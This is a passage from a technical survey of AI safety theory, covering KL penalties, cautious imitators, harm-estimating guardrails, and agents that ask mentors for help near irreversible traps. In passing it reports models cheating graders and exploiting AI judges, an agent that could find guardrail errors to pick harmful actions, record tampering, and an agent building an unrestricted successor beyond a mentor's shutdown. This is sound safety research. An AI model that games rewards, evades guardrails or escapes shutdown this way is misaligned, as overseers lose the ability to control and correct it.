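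Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of an accompanying course that reasoning models were often trained without the penalty and that it is now disappearing from the training of agents that use tools. The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses neither a penalty nor a reference policy for its Kimi K2 and K3 models. *GLM-5* (2026) describes removing the penalty from another Chinese model's reasoning training to speed up improvement. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a penalty whose strength varies by subject and which can be weak or absent for mathematics. These developers all publish their methods, but the makers of the strongest closed models mostly do not.

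Lambert adds that training on a model's own outputs tends to keep it close to where it started even without a penalty, and that checkable rewards are much harder to exploit than learned ones. Neither point undermines the theorem. A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety, whether designers enforce it or it arises on its own. Models exploit programmed graders too. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without regularisation cheated its grader 49.8% of the time under one of the prompts tested. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but mostly by preventing useful learning. The model's accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its level before training.

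Results with learned rewards are mixed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a model to score well with a flawed AI judge, using five KL penalty strengths from 0 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar exploitation at every strength. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty clearly helped with an ordinary reward model, but the agent did better without any penalty when the reward model was trained to give low estimates for unfamiliar answers. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites a separate theoretical weakness that Kwa and colleagues described in 2024. The penalty can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are not rare enough. These findings concern ordinary failures of the penalty and do not test the theorem, but they give little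 reason to rely on KL regularisation alone.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

As a remedy, the authors propose keeping the penalty but replacing the base policy, a full Bayesian mixture, with the conservative imitator of 2022, which they call $\nu_\alpha$. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it.

The proof takes one line. As long as the true model $\mu$ of the person is among the plausible ones, $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action more probability than $\mu$ does. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

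$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu),$$

and any agent within a given distance of the imitator is also within that distance of the person. A small enough $\alpha$ makes it very likely that the true model stays in the plausible set. In the button example, the true model gives pressing a probability of zero, so the minimum is zero as well, and no finite budget allows the agent to press it.

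The old rule amounts to "don't do anything that you *know* I would never do", which permits whatever the model is unsure about, while the new rule forbids it. Even under the new rule, the agent is only as safe as it would be with a limit on its KL divergence from the actual person's behavior, so it could still often make mistakes that the person rarely makes.

If the plausible models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero. The agent must then be able to take no action, and preferably to ask a person instead. Cohen and colleagues proved that these queries become rare over time when the imitator acts on its own, but the UAI paper does not extend the proof to an optimiser that steers into situations of its own choosing. It is also not known how to compute the imitator at a useful scale. Several separately trained networks might stand in for the set of plausible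 models, but the authors are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the explanations that matter.

The remedy also limits what the agent can achieve. One forum commenter wrote that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that if past rewards provide enough information about a new situation to guide the agent, past behaviour probably does too. A third disagreed, because people can judge results they would never have reached themselves. For example, they might reward an AI for curing malaria, even though many of the steps would make no sense as human actions. This is a strong objection to using the rule for frontier research. The authors accept much of it, and aim for an agent that is "decently-superhuman" and does not cause a catastrophe.

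### A bound on the chance of harm

Another approach is to check each action before it happens, instead of keeping the agent close to a person. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; also at UAI 2025) studies a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Hutter is not among the paper's seven authors, but the proofs reuse his group's methods. Such a guardrail is one intended use of Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain without pursuing goals.

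The authors imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct. In a vote, the majority could overrule the member who correctly predicts harm. Relying on whichever member predicts the most harm avoids this, but it lets a member with an implausible theory block any action. The task is to be cautious while considering only the theories that are still plausible.

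#### Independent data

Suppose first that each observation is drawn independently from the same distribution. The correct theory $\tau^*$ then ends up with nearly all the weight, because every rival steadily loses weight relative to it. If the true probability of an outcome is 0.6 and a rival assigns it 0.5, a thousand observations typically reduce the rival's relative weight by a factor of around 500 million.

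The guardrail multiplies each theory's current weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some finite amount of data, this theory never predicts a lower probability of harm than the true one. If the true theory has a weight of 0.9 and predicts a 2% chance of harm, its product is 0.018. A rival with a weight of 0.1 has a larger product only if it predicts more than an 18% chance, so picking the rival would make the guardrail too cautious.

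The rule can fail before there is enough data. If the true theory has a weight of 0.1 and predicts a 50% chance of harm, a rival with a weight of 0.9 that predicts 10% has the larger product of weight and predicted harm, so the guardrail underestimates the danger by a factor of five. The theorem gives no figure for how much data is enough.

#### Dependent data

An agent that learns as it acts does not produce independent data, because its choices affect what it sees. The agent may therefore never come to favor the true theory, as in the example with two levers.

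With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the true theory still never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight, by the martingale argument from the earlier papers. Dividing the largest product of weight and predicted harm by $\delta w(\tau^*)$ therefore gives a limit on harm. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, this multiplies the product by 2,000, so the limit is usually above 1 and useless.

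The better bound applies the conservative imitator's top set, with its threshold $\alpha$, to theories of the world. If $\alpha<\delta\,w(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action $x$ under consideration,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*)\ \le\ \max_{\tau\,\in\,\text{top set}} P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau).$$

The imitator takes the lowest probability of an action, while the guardrail takes the highest probability of harm. In the same example, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005, so a theory with 0.05% of the weight can be enough to block an action. The theorem does not limit how often this causes false alarms.

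This bound helps with the problem behind BoMAI's memory cell. Suppose one theory defines harm by what actually happens and another by what the system records. The two agree until the recording fails, so data cannot separate them before then, and afterwards the data favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are very likely to stay in the top set until the first failure. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

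#### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten features, each present or absent, which the agent can see. A machine's average payout is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and random noise is added to every payout. The agent starts out treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. If a payout exceeds a threshold, set at about the average payout of the best machine, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The machines with the highest average payouts are therefore also the most likely to explode. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps.

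For comparison, one guardrail was given the true list, and another used the average probability of harm over all lists. Both prevented nearly all explosions when they blocked any action above a very low risk. With a limit of 10% per action, explosions became frequent even with the guardrail that had the true list. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the total risk over those 25 actions to 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action.

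The top-set guardrail's behavior depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked little and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions this game violates, was about as cautious as the top-set guardrail with a low $\alpha$.

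With 1,024 equally likely lists, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005, well into the range where caution keeps the agent from doing much. In a separate test in which the agent chose machines at random, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees for larger values of $\alpha$, but the overestimates of risk were mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk. The game therefore gives designers no clear reason to prefer the top set to a simple average, unless they want the guarantee itself and can accept an agent that does very little.

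Bengio and colleagues list the excess caution first among six open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce it, as in the 2020 paper on pessimism. Other problems concern computation, since a real guardrail would have to weigh theories of the whole world and find the most alarming plausible one before every action. They propose training neural networks to estimate the answers, but networks make mistakes. The last problem is how to stop the agent from finding those mistakes and choosing harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe.

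## 2024 to 2026: error rates for agents that can ask for help

Mentee, BoMAI and the pessimistic agent of 2020 all eventually match their mentors' performance, but nobody has proved how soon. Learning theorists usually want an algorithm whose total regret over $T$ steps grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. They also want the number of queries to grow more slowly than $T$. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers mostly outside Hutter's group proved bounds of this kind for environments with traps.

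### Help in a finite world

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a regret bound for an agent that can hand decisions to an advisor, and knew of no earlier bound for such an agent. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The agent has a list of $N$ hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state has at least some fixed chance of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. Such an advisor may still earn very little reward. If no action is dangerous, for example, an advisor who chooses at random meets these conditions, so an agent that always delegated would do badly.

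At the start of each interval, Kosoy's agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before every action, it checks the other hypotheses it still holds. If the advisor would never take the action under one of them, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent lets the advisor choose instead. If the advisor takes the doubtful action, the hypothesis that excluded it is false, and if the advisor keeps choosing something else, the hypothesis the agent drew tends to become less probable. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

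An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ has an effective horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and Kosoy's bounds use this number in place of $T$. Total regret is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For a horizon of 100 million steps, that gives a regret of about a million and about 100 delegations, before constants, which can be large. The regret bound grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$, so going from 4 hypotheses to 100 multiplies it by more than 125. Designers must also choose the discount factor in advance, because the threshold and interval length depend on it.

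Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues studied another kind of help in the same year. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, the learner names a policy and receives a rollout, a sample of what would happen if somebody followed that policy. This is closer to consulting a simulator than to asking a person. In a large class of environments with traps, what they call the active regret is of order $\sqrt T$, and the rollouts contain about $\log T$ steps in total. Over a million steps, these are 1,000 and 14, again before constants. However, Plaut and colleagues point out that one constant reflects how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case it makes both bounds grow in proportion to $T$.

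Both results need a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent with enough time can then ask about every state, but in the real world nobody meets exactly the same state twice. They add that both regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of states. This last claim does not match Kosoy's theorem, whose stated bound contains the number of hypotheses instead.

### The chance of surviving every step

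*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, which Plaut and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, allows infinitely many situations but leaves reward out. At each step the agent sees an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers that describes its situation. It then either chooses an action $a_t$ or asks the mentor, who has a fixed policy $\pi^m$. The payoff $p_t(x_t,a_t)$ is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

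$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(x_t,a_t),$$

and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

Small losses matter much more in a product of payoffs than in a sum. If the payoff is 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps, the average loss is only 0.001, but the agent's probability of surviving the whole run is about 0.37. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, rather than the average, to go to zero as the planned length of the run, $T$, grows. This is possible even though danger accumulates during a run, because the agent knows $T$ in advance and is more careful from the beginning when $T$ is larger.

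The agent never observes its payoffs. A driver who gets home safely does not find out whether the risk of a crash was one in a thousand or one in a million. Everything the agent learns comes from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply them to situations it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference here, because it is so hard to compute, and assume local generalisation. If the mentor took a certain action in situation $x'$, that action is almost as safe in a similar situation $x$ as the one the mentor would take there:

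$$\big|\,p_t(x,\pi^m(x))-p_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\,\big|\ \le\ G\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

With $G=0.5$ and two situations 0.01 apart, using the old answer adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how one describes a situation. A 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray is probably about as dangerous as a 3-millimetre spot, so an agent can treat them alike. But if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, the assumption would fail for any description that placed the two spots close together. The agent does not need to know $G$ or the right description, as long as it can find the distance to the nearest earlier example. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid mistakes entirely, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this requirement is too strict to meet even when the mentor's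 policy is fairly easy to learn.

### Why occasional questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalisation is not enough by itself. If the number of queries grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

Their proof uses inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and divides this interval into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a slight risk that is greatest in the middle and falls to zero at the boundaries. The safe action can therefore differ from one section to the next without breaking local generalisation, and a question about one section reveals nothing about its neighbours.

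For example, if an agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps, with 10,000 sections and $G=1$, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The agent can only guess in those sections, so it chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and together they leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

With a million sections, each wrong choice would carry so little risk that the agent would survive with a probability of at least 0.6. The proof requires many more sections than questions and many fewer sections than steps, which is possible whenever the agent asks on a vanishing share of its steps.

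### Mentors whose policy is learnable

In this proof, the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily irregular. For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class would be learnable if mistakes were harmless.

Learning theory has two standard measures of how hard a class of policies is to learn. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the inputs one at a time can force on even the best learner. Policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance" have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can always place the next obstacle within the range of distances still in doubt.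 The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with inputs that are not too heavily concentrated in any small region.

To limit how many mistakes the agent makes, the algorithm uses a version of a standard method called Hedge. It keeps a weight on each of a finite set of policies that approximates the class, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. The algorithm also limits how bad each mistake can be. Before acting, the agent looks for the nearest earlier situation where the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks the mentor.

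Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the regret falls as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. At these rates, if each situation is described by one number ($n = 1$) and the run lasts a million steps ($T = 10^6$), the agent asks for help on about one step in ten, and its chance of survival is within about one percentage point of its mentor's.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the mentor. An agent needs no skill to match a mentor who would almost certainly cause a catastrophe over the same run. Plaut and colleagues think that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon the application if there is none.

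### From survival to reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything. The ICML paper ended with the open question of whether an agent with only one attempt at a Markov decision process with traps could keep both its regret and its number of queries growing more slowly than $T$. Plaut and colleagues proved that it can, even with infinitely many states, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (JMLR, 2026).

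They measure regret on separate paths. Let $s_t$ be the states that the agent reaches, and let $s_t^m$ be the states that the mentor would have reached from the same start while acting alone. If $r$ is the reward, the regret is

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The proof consists of three reductions. A reduction shows that anyone who can solve one problem can also solve another.

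1. **From constant to occasional feedback.** Start with a learner that finds out the mentor's choice after every step. Since the class contains the mentor's policy, the best such learner makes at most $d$ mistakes, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension. Now let it find out only on about $k$ steps chosen at random, and ignore the others. It discovers each mistake with probability $k/T$, so it makes at most $dT/k$ mistakes on average.
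2. **From few mistakes to little danger.** Let the agent also ask whenever the nearest relevant example is further away than some radius $\rho$. Each remaining mistake adds at most $G\rho$ to the risk, for a total of at most $G\rho\,dT/k$. The extra questions grow in proportion to $1/\rho^{n}$, roughly the number of small balls that it takes to fill the space of situations.
3. **From little danger to high reward.** Leave the algorithm as it is. If its total added risk is at most $R$, its regret in the Markov decision process is at most $(T+1)R$.

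Suppose $n$, $d$ and $G$ are all 1 and the run lasts a million steps. The paper's choices of $k$ and $\rho$ are then about 31,600 and 0.001. The agent makes about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk, so $R$ is about 0.032. Its regret is then at most about 32,000 out of a possible million, and it asks for help on a little more than 3% of steps.

The third reduction is the surprising one, because avoiding disaster in a particular environment does not usually bring a high reward. It works because the agent never sees its payoffs, so they cannot influence what it does, and the bound on danger holds at once for all payoff functions that satisfy local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues use payoff functions that measure the probability of moving into any chosen set of states. The agent must therefore reach good states almost as often as its mentor does, as well as avoid bad ones.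 With each departure from the mentor's path, the agent can lose at most the rewards of all the remaining steps, which explains the factor of about $T$.

The agent also ignores any rewards it could observe, so it can only copy its mentor. Kosoy's agent, which knows how much each state is worth, approaches the best possible policy even with a mediocre advisor.

### The price of many dimensions

In $n$ dimensions, the bounds on regret and on queries both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For large $n$, this is nearly linear in $T$.

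| Dimensions, $n$ | Exponent of $T$ | Steps before the bound lets the agent ask on only 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 0.875 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 0.955 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.995 | 10²⁰² |

A small photograph has thousands of dimensions if every pixel counts as one. The problem arises because examples have to be spread over the whole space. Traps don't cause it, since Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state problems where every mistake is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recorded demonstrations could supply many of the examples before the agent starts.

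The distance check may be the harder obstacle in practice, because the agent must always recognise an unfamiliar situation and nobody knows how to build a detector that does so reliably. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and knows the class of policies. Within these limits, it gives a bound on how much an agent with a mentor can lose from the first step to the last, which the theorems on general environments do not provide.

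### What should count as regret?

Plaut and colleagues criticize most earlier work on mentors, including the 2020 agent and Mentee, for measuring reward "relative to prior errors", meaning only from situations the agent itself has reached. Kosoy made a similar objection in 2019 to theorems that compare policies episode by episode and take the results of earlier episodes as given. Kosoy observed that algorithms designed to score well on such a measure in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

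The criticism accurately describes the performance theorem in the 2020 paper. Cohen and Hutter themselves noted that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments.

But they also proved a separate safety theorem, which guards against many of the failures that the performance theorem allows. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a simple event, and opening either of the two doors for the first time is such an event. The agent will therefore probably let its mentor choose a door, and end up on the side the mentor chooses.

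The two theorems together do not give a regret bound on separate paths. The safety theorem protects only against the first occurrence of an event. If a mentor accidentally breaks a vase, the theorem does not directly prevent the agent from breaking all the others. One can count "the second broken vase" and "the third broken vase" as further events, but these take more bits to describe and so require more pessimism. Neither theorem limits the reward the agent forgoes while learning.

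The newer bound holds only for Markov decision processes in which similar states behave similarly, while the 2020 theorems cover general environments and need no measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues can use a better definition of regret because they assume more about the environment.

### Golden handcuffs

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen obtained a rate for general environments. Their paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describes a version of AIXI that is simpler than the 2020 agent because it averages over its hypotheses instead of taking the worst of a set.

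The agent is cautious because it considers large losses that never actually occur. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses include rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number the designers choose. Squeezing the real rewards into the top of the range the agent considers possible has the same effect. If $L=99$, they occupy the top hundredth. An agent that has come to expect rewards near the top of the range has little to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose. In one variant, all the rewards are between 0 and 1, and the agent treats the probability missing from AIXI's mixture as a loss of $L$ per step. Wyeth and Hutter had already studied the kind of average this requires.

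Suppose the agent thinks that a plan has a probability $P$ of bringing a reward of $-L$ at every step from now on, and otherwise brings a perfect reward of 1. The plan's value is

$$(1-P)\cdot 1+P\cdot(-L)\;=\;1-(L+1)P .$$

With $L=99$ and $P=0.02$, the plan's value is $0.98-1.98=-1$. If the worst possible reward were 0, the plan would be worth 0.98, and a reward maximiser would carry it out.

Two triggers give control to a mentor:

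- **Safety.** If the value of the best available plan is $-1$ or less, a mentor chooses the next action. In the example, this happens when every plan carries at least the 2% risk. If some familiar plan is worth 0.5, the agent follows that plan and does not need help.
- **Exploration.** At step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, the agent picks a mentor at random from a list and lets that mentor act for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

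The agent does not need hypotheses about its mentors, so only the environment has to be realizable. However, with $\gamma=0.99$, mentors are in control roughly 70% of the time around step one million, because each random handover lasts about 230 steps and the agent then acts for only about 100 steps before the next one. The mentors' share falls to about 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

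### The rate, and whose history it uses

The performance theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors, leaving out any that it very rarely selects. Writing $V^{\mathrm{GH}}_\mu$ for the agent's value and $V^{\tau}_\mu$ for the value of mentor $\tau$, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that

$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\Big(0,\ \max_{\tau}V_\mu^{\tau}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\mathrm{GH}}(h_{<t})\Big)^2$$

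grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\ln T$. It follows that the agent is worse than its best mentor by any given margin on at most about $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ of the first $T$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as sublinear regret. Squaring makes small gaps smaller still, though. For the plain sum of the gaps, their theorem implies a bound of only about $T^{5/6}$, which is still sublinear.

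Both values start from $h_{<t}$, the history that the agent itself produced, so the objection of Plaut and colleagues applies to this rate as well. An agent that had already ruined everything would easily satisfy the theorem, so this result also needs a separate theorem about safety.

The bound is also loose. With $L=99$, one of its terms is $60{,}000\,T^{2/3}$. The sum it bounds can never exceed $T$, so the theorem gives no information until $T$ is above 200 trillion.

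For the safety trigger there is a more useful result, because the expected number of times it calls a mentor is finite:

$$\mathbb E\,\big[\text{number of safety calls}\big]\ \le\ \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)} .$$

The best plan's value can fall to $-1$ only if the agent assigns a probability of at least $1/L$, on a discounted average, to future rewards being negative or missing. Real rewards are never negative or missing, so this belief is always an error, and realizability limits the total error an agent can make. If $L=99$, $\gamma=0.99$ and the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, the agent makes at most about 686,000 safety calls in its lifetime. The 2020 paper proved that the corresponding condition, a pessimistic value of 0, occurs finitely often, but it gave no such bound because confidence about the entire future can grow extremely slowly. Ebtekar and Cohen avoid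 this problem by using discounting, which makes only the near future important.

### How new is the present moment?

Ebtekar and Cohen need a measure of novelty to prove safety. They use stopping complexity, which Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced in 2017 and Mikhail Andreev and colleagues developed in 2018. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning, one bit at a time, and halts at exactly that moment. The program has to recognise where to stop, but it does not have to reproduce the history.

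In a warehouse, "halt when the fire alarm first sounds" is a short program, so the first alarm is a very novel moment. After thousands of alarms, the program must also specify which alarm to halt at, and specifying the 5,000th takes about 20 extra bits. An uneventful moment is usually not novel, because it is hard to single out. However, the measure has the same oddity as the 2020 theorem, in that a step with a very simple number counts as novel even if nothing happens.

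A related quantity, the stopping probability $M_{\mathrm{stop}}$, is the chance that a program made of random bits halts at the present moment. It is high when short programs halt at that moment. Since a program halts at most once, the stopping probabilities across a history add up to at most 1. At most 1,000 moments can therefore have a stopping probability of one in a thousand or more, however long the agent runs.

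The safety theorem, which has a short proof, states that the safety trigger gives control to a mentor when the stopping probability is at least $C/(L+1)$, where $C$ is a constant.

1. Take a program for any environment that fits the history so far, and a program that halts at the present moment. Combine them into a new environment, which behaves like the original until the second program halts and gives a reward of $-L$ forever after.
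2. AIXI's class contains all these combinations, and the instructions for combining two programs take a fixed number of bits, $b$. The agent must therefore give a probability of at least $2^{-b}M_{\mathrm{stop}}$ to a permanent loss that starts now.
3. By the formula for the value of a risky plan, the agent's value is at most $1-(L+1)\,2^{-b}M_{\mathrm{stop}}$. This is $-1$ or less once $M_{\mathrm{stop}}$ reaches $2^{b+1}/(L+1)$.

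The same calculation applies to the history plus one more action, so the agent never chooses an action that would itself create a moment that novel.

In the 2020 proof, the environment that turned bad was a copy of the true one, and the argument failed if the true environment lost too much weight. Here every environment has copies that turn bad, so the guarantee holds with certainty instead of high probability and does not depend on $w(\mu)$. The proof would hold even if the true environment were outside the agent's class, which is unusual among the theorems in this field. Only the results about performance and the number of safety calls need the true environment to be in the class (realizability).

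### What the handcuffs cost

For a specific event $E$, the theorem implies that if

$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C'},$$

the agent never causes $E$ before one of its mentors does. $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event, and $C'$ is another constant. If $E$ happens for some other reason, the agent hands over at once, and the mentor can take precautions or shut it down.

The protection also lasts beyond the first occurrence. The agent can cause the $n$th occurrence only if $n\log_2^2(n+1)$ is greater than $L\cdot2^{-K(E)-C'}$. If $K(E)+C'$ is 20 bits and $L=2^{30}$, the agent cannot cause the event until it has happened 37 times. This partly answers the worry about the vases, because a single accident by a mentor does not allow the agent to repeat it, although enough repetitions by the mentor eventually do.

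Safety and performance conflict sharply here. An event that needs 20 bits, constant included, requires an $L$ of about a million. The performance bound is then uninformative for the first $3\times10^{38}$ steps, and each further bit multiplies this number by 64. These are limits of the proof, and a real agent might learn much faster. Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments to test whether any setting of $L$ is both safe and useful. Their agent is not computable, so any experiment would have to approximate it.

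They also discuss problems that a larger $L$ would not solve. The guarantee assumes that the mentors never cause the catastrophe, but a mentor may have to take over in a situation they would never have entered themselves, which the agent or another mentor created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

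The table compares these results with the 2020 agent, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Paper | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2019 | Finitely many states and hypotheses; an advisor who avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Regret of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ against the best policy, counting losses in traps | Order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ |
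| *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, 2019 | Finitely many states; rollouts on request | Active regret of order $\sqrt T$, with a constant that depends on how bad traps are | Order $\log T$ rollout steps |
| Cohen and Hutter, 2020 | General environment; realizability for the environment and the mentor | Value eventually matches the mentor's on the agent's own history; probably never the first to cause a simple event | Query probability goes to zero, with no rate |
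| Plaut and colleagues, ICML 2025 | Local generalisation; a learnable class that contains the mentor's policy | Added chance of catastrophe falls as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, judged on the agent's own inputs | Order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ |
| Plaut and colleagues, JMLR 2026 | The same, in a Markov decision process that may have infinitely many states | Regret of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ against the mentor, on separate paths | Order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
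| Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026 | General environment; realizability for the environment, needed only for performance | Worse than the best mentor on at most about $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ steps, on the agent's own history; never the first to cause a simple event | Order $T^{2/3}$ steps for exploration, plus a finite number for safety |

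## 2020 to 2026: who cites this work outside AI safety

Michael Cohen's page in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists seven papers he published at general machine learning venues between 2019 and 2025. Four of them present the main safety theorems: the AAAI 2020 paper on BoMAI, the COLT 2020 paper on pessimism, the JMLR 2022 paper on imitation and the UAI 2025 paper on KL regularisation. Although these venues have many readers outside AI safety, the little evidence there is suggests that few of them have used the theorems. A less technical argument by some of the same researchers reached newspapers, a parliamentary committee and the journal *Science*.

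### Citation counts

Exaly's *Marcus Hutter* (2024) lists citation counts for 117 of Hutter's publications as of 1 February 2024. The AAAI paper had 5 citations, four years after the conference.

| Subject of the paper | Year | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of machine intelligence | 2007 | 358 |
| Learning speed in finite Markov decision processes | 2012 | 67 |
| Thompson sampling in general environments | 2017 | 58 |
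| Reward tampering | 2021 | 18 |
| Asymptotic optimality | 2011 | 10 |
| BoMAI (AAAI) | 2020 | 5 |
| Inq, the strongly optimal agent | 2019 | 3 |
| BoMAI, journal version | 2021 | 1 |
| Exploration and destruction | 2021 | 0 |

These figures compare the AAAI paper only with Hutter's other work, not with other papers from AAAI 2020. Automatic indexes also miss many citations, and some of the five may be self-citations. But in the same index, the paper on reward tampering, which is also about safety, has 18 citations in three years or less.

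Neither Exaly nor Rankless provides a usable citation count for the other three papers, published at COLT, JMLR and UAI. Exaly does not list the COLT and JMLR papers, and the UAI paper came out after its count. Rankless' profile *Michael K. Cohen*, built on the open database OpenAlex, merges Cohen with a namesake who studied prostate cancer and gives the citations of nine papers without their titles. These indexes therefore don't show whether the three papers are cited more or less than others at the same venues.

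### Six papers that cite the theorems

How authors use a theorem matters more than how many cite it. The table covers six later papers on closely related problems. They are not a random sample and are too few for percentages.

| Citing paper | Authors | Use of the earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2021 | The authors of the AAAI paper | Extends the AAAI theorems |
| *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, 2025 | Cohen, Hutter and two others | Builds its remedy on the 2022 imitation theorems |
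| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Cohen and six others | Applies the imitator's top set to theories of harm |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Safety researchers | Mentions the pessimistic agent and Mentee |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2026 | Safety researchers | Criticises how earlier theorems measure regret |
| Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026 | Cohen and one other | Continues the work on mentors and unprecedented events |

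Only papers that Cohen co-wrote build on the theorems. The UAI paper's proof, for example, relies on the earlier limit on the cautious imitator's probabilities.

The mention in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues is typical. One sentence names the pessimistic agent and Mentee, along with Kosoy's work, as studies that combine Bayesian inference with asking for help. The paper takes its own proofs from online learning. The 2026 paper cites Lattimore and Hutter's asymptotic optimality as an example of the kind of standard it rejects. None of the six comes from another field or from a learning theorist with no interest in safety.

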